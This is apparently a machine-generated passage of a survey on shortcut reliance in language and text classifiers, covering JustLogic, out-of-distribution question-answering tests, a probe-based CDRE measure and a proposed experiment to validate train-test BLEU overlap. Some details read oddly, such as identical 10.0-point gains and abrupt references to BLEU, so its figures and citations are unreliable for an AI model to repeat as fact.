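*JustLogic* (2025), a logic benchmark, also shows the difference between what surface cues can solve and what a model uses. A model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A simple rule answers "uncertain" when the statement's content does not occur in the paragraph, and otherwise looks for negation phrases. This rule, which uses overlap within each example, scores 71.8 per cent, higher than six of the ten language models tested. On the items the rule gets wrong, GPT-5.5's accuracy is 83.2 per cent,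 down from 88.8 overall, so it can solve most of them by other means. Llama3-70B's accuracy falls from 64.6 per cent overall to 49.1 on the same items.

The shortcut may not explain all of that drop. Fewer of the items on which the rule fails have the answer "uncertain", and Llama3-70B gets nearly all "uncertain" items right. Based on its accuracy for each answer, this difference would account for about half the drop. But the shortcut may be part of why it gets the "uncertain" items right, so the calculation doesn't show how much the model relies on overlap.

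### Test sets from other sources

An out-of-distribution test set requires no list of shortcuts. Researchers take data for the same task from another source and assume that a shortcut learned in training will fail there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with models trained on SQuAD, a widely used dataset for finding the answer to a question in a passage.

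The team ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as preferring answers close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Accuracy on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA was a good guide to average shortcut reliance, with values of 0.81, 0.76 and 0.75. The value was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. At 0.09, two rankings without ties put only about 55 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. Even when the overall correlation was good, the most accurate model was not always the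 least reliant on shortcuts. Choosing the most accurate model on NewsQA or Natural Questions could mean choosing one with 23 per cent more average shortcut reliance.

Accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set had a τ of 0.70, much better than accuracy on the two worst outside datasets. The study did not measure train-test overlap, but SQuAD's validation questions presumably resemble its training questions more closely than those datasets do. If so, the test with more familiar wording was the better guide to shortcut reliance.

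Datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same five shortcuts. When the model was trained on either SQuAD or Natural Questions, its accuracy was an average of 3.2 per cent lower where a shortcut did not apply. The average drop was 15.3 per cent for TriviaQA and 16.2 per cent for SearchQA. A model that has learned such a shortcut from one dataset may therefore be able to use it on another.

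Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews relies on the word "not", which people use mostly in negative reviews of both films and restaurants. The classifier could then do well on restaurant reviews too, despite the new vocabulary, so different wording doesn't guarantee a fair test.

Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because models learned them strongly from TriviaQA, which was still the best dataset for ranking models. The team suspects that unusual formats also matter. For example, SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, so accuracy on SearchQA may mostly measure how well a model handles those markers.

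A low out-of-distribution score can also result from a change in class proportions rather than from shortcuts. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of fake articles and 70 per cent of real ones. Its accuracy is 80 per cent if the two kinds are equally common, but 74 per cent if four fifths of the articles are real. The fake-news audit *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* therefore includes an analysis with matched class proportions, to separate this effect from a decline in the classifier's ability to tell fake articles from real ones.

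### Directions inside the model

Some researchers look for shortcut reliance in a model's internal representations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property of a text from these numbers, and its weights define a direction among them. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one probe to detect the label and another to detect the shortcut, then measures how closely their directions align:

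CDRE = |w_label · w_shortcut| / (‖w_label‖ × ‖w_shortcut‖)

The vectors w are the weights of the two probes. CDRE (correlation-dependent representational entanglement) is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel. Since a model can represent a shortcut without relying on it, Singh hypothesizes that the harm comes when the shortcut's direction aligns with the label's.

Singh planted two shortcuts in film-review sentences from SST-2. The first put negative examples in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second added "Speaker 1:" to positive examples and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. A third experiment used within-example overlap in MNLI. Singh used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B and varied how many training examples carried the shortcut.

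Llama's accuracy on clean text fell from 93.2 per cent without the shortcut to 49.0 per cent when 99 per cent of the examples followed the capitalisation rule. Gemma's fell from 91.8 to 60.2. The standard version of SST-2 is already in lower case, so the clean sentences may have looked like positive training examples. A model that labelled them all positive would score about 50 per cent. That would still be shortcut reliance, but the "clean" test would be closer to a test in which the cue is wrong half the time.

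To address this, Singh penalized alignment between the two directions during training. These runs used 10,000 training examples instead of 2,000, so the starting accuracies differ from those above.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Within-example overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 |
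| Within-example overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 |

The penalty did not help with the speaker prefix. Singh explains that CDRE was already below 0.01 in that case, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitalisation, and concludes that CDRE can be used to identify when the penalty will work.

But models with a low CDRE could still rely on the prefix. After ordinary training, Llama was 14.0 points more accurate on text with the prefix than without it. A different remedy, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, reduced this gap to 11.9 points. In the smaller runs, Llama's gap for the prefix was 30 points, twice its gap for within-example overlap, although Singh's plots show similar CDRE values for the two shortcuts. The remedy's results also need replication, because a gain of exactly 10.0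 points in four separate comparisons would be very unlikely by chance.

CDRE requires access to a model's internal states and examples labelled for both the task and the shortcut. It may help explain why a model fails, but it is a poor standard for judging BLEU until researchers have validated it more thoroughly against the model's behaviour.

### A design for validating train-test BLEU

Planting a shortcut makes validation much easier because the researcher then knows which cue to test and how well it predicts the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted shortcuts to check methods that explain a classifier's predictions. The shortcuts included single words and words that mattered only in a particular context.

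In one set-up in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted a word that agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time in half of the training data and 90 per cent of the time in the other half. In the test data it always disagreed. They compared ordinary training with *invariant risk minimisation*, a method that penalises reliance on patterns whose strength varies between parts of the training data. Across three datasets and three ways of creating the shortcut, invariant risk minimisation was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

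To validate BLEU, researchers could take a balanced set of film reviews and add the word "honestly" to a tenth of them, in both the training and test sets. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) used the same word as a planted cue. In different versions of the data, 50, 70, 90 or 100 per cent of the reviews with "honestly" would be negative. The 50 per cent version is a control in which the word does not predict the label. Some versions should use much rarer cues, since *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* found a significant effect from actors' names that appeared in only 0.1 per cent of training reviews.

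The researchers would then vary overlap separately by having a language model paraphrase none, a third, two thirds or all of the training reviews while keeping "honestly" in place. They would have to keep the number and length of the reviews constant, and paraphrase positive and negative reviews alike so that traces of paraphrasing don't become a new shortcut. They could check for unintended cues with a baseline that uses only surface features.

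Four shortcut strengths and four levels of overlap give 16 combinations. Three independently constructed versions of each would make 48 datasets. Training each of three kinds of model five times on every dataset would take 720 runs, but the correlation would still have only 48 data points, because BLEU has one value per dataset under a given set of rules.

To measure reliance, the researchers would insert "honestly" into positive test reviews and count how many more of them the classifier labels negative. Subtracting the same figure for the control models would correct for any disruption caused by the insertion itself. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* made a similar comparison. When 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained names, accuracy was 77 per cent on the original test reviews and about 44 per cent on the same reviews with misleading names.

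BLEU does not depend on labels, so it cannot measure the shortcut's strength here. The experiment can still show whether overlap affects reliance when that strength stays the same. BLEU might still be useful if overlap and shortcuts tend to occur together in real data, for instance because annotators who reuse stock phrases create both.

A second experiment would therefore take datasets with a strong planted shortcut and apply real debiasing methods that change the data, such as filtering, rewriting and adding examples. Each dataset should also contain a second shortcut, unknown to the people doing the debiasing, to catch models that switch from one to the other. In some datasets, the shortcut should be a set of synonyms. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* has 15, including "to be honest" and "frankly speaking". If some of the synonyms appear only in the training data and others only in the test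 data, the exact wording of the shortcut differs between the two sets, but a classifier that has learned what the phrases have in common can still use it.

Claim A, that high overlap indicates shortcut reliance, would gain support if reliance rose with BLEU among datasets with the same shortcut strength, for every kind of model. Support for claim B, that a fall in overlap indicates less reliance, would require larger falls in BLEU after debiasing to accompany larger falls in total reliance on the two shortcuts. This relationship would have to hold for methods and shortcuts that were not used to choose the BLEU settings, and when debiasing is compared with randomly deleting the same number of reviews.

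BLEU should also predict reliance better than local mutual information and ordinary test accuracy, which are about as easy to obtain. If it met these conditions on several datasets, researchers could reasonably use a fall in BLEU as evidence of debiasing for similar tasks and models.
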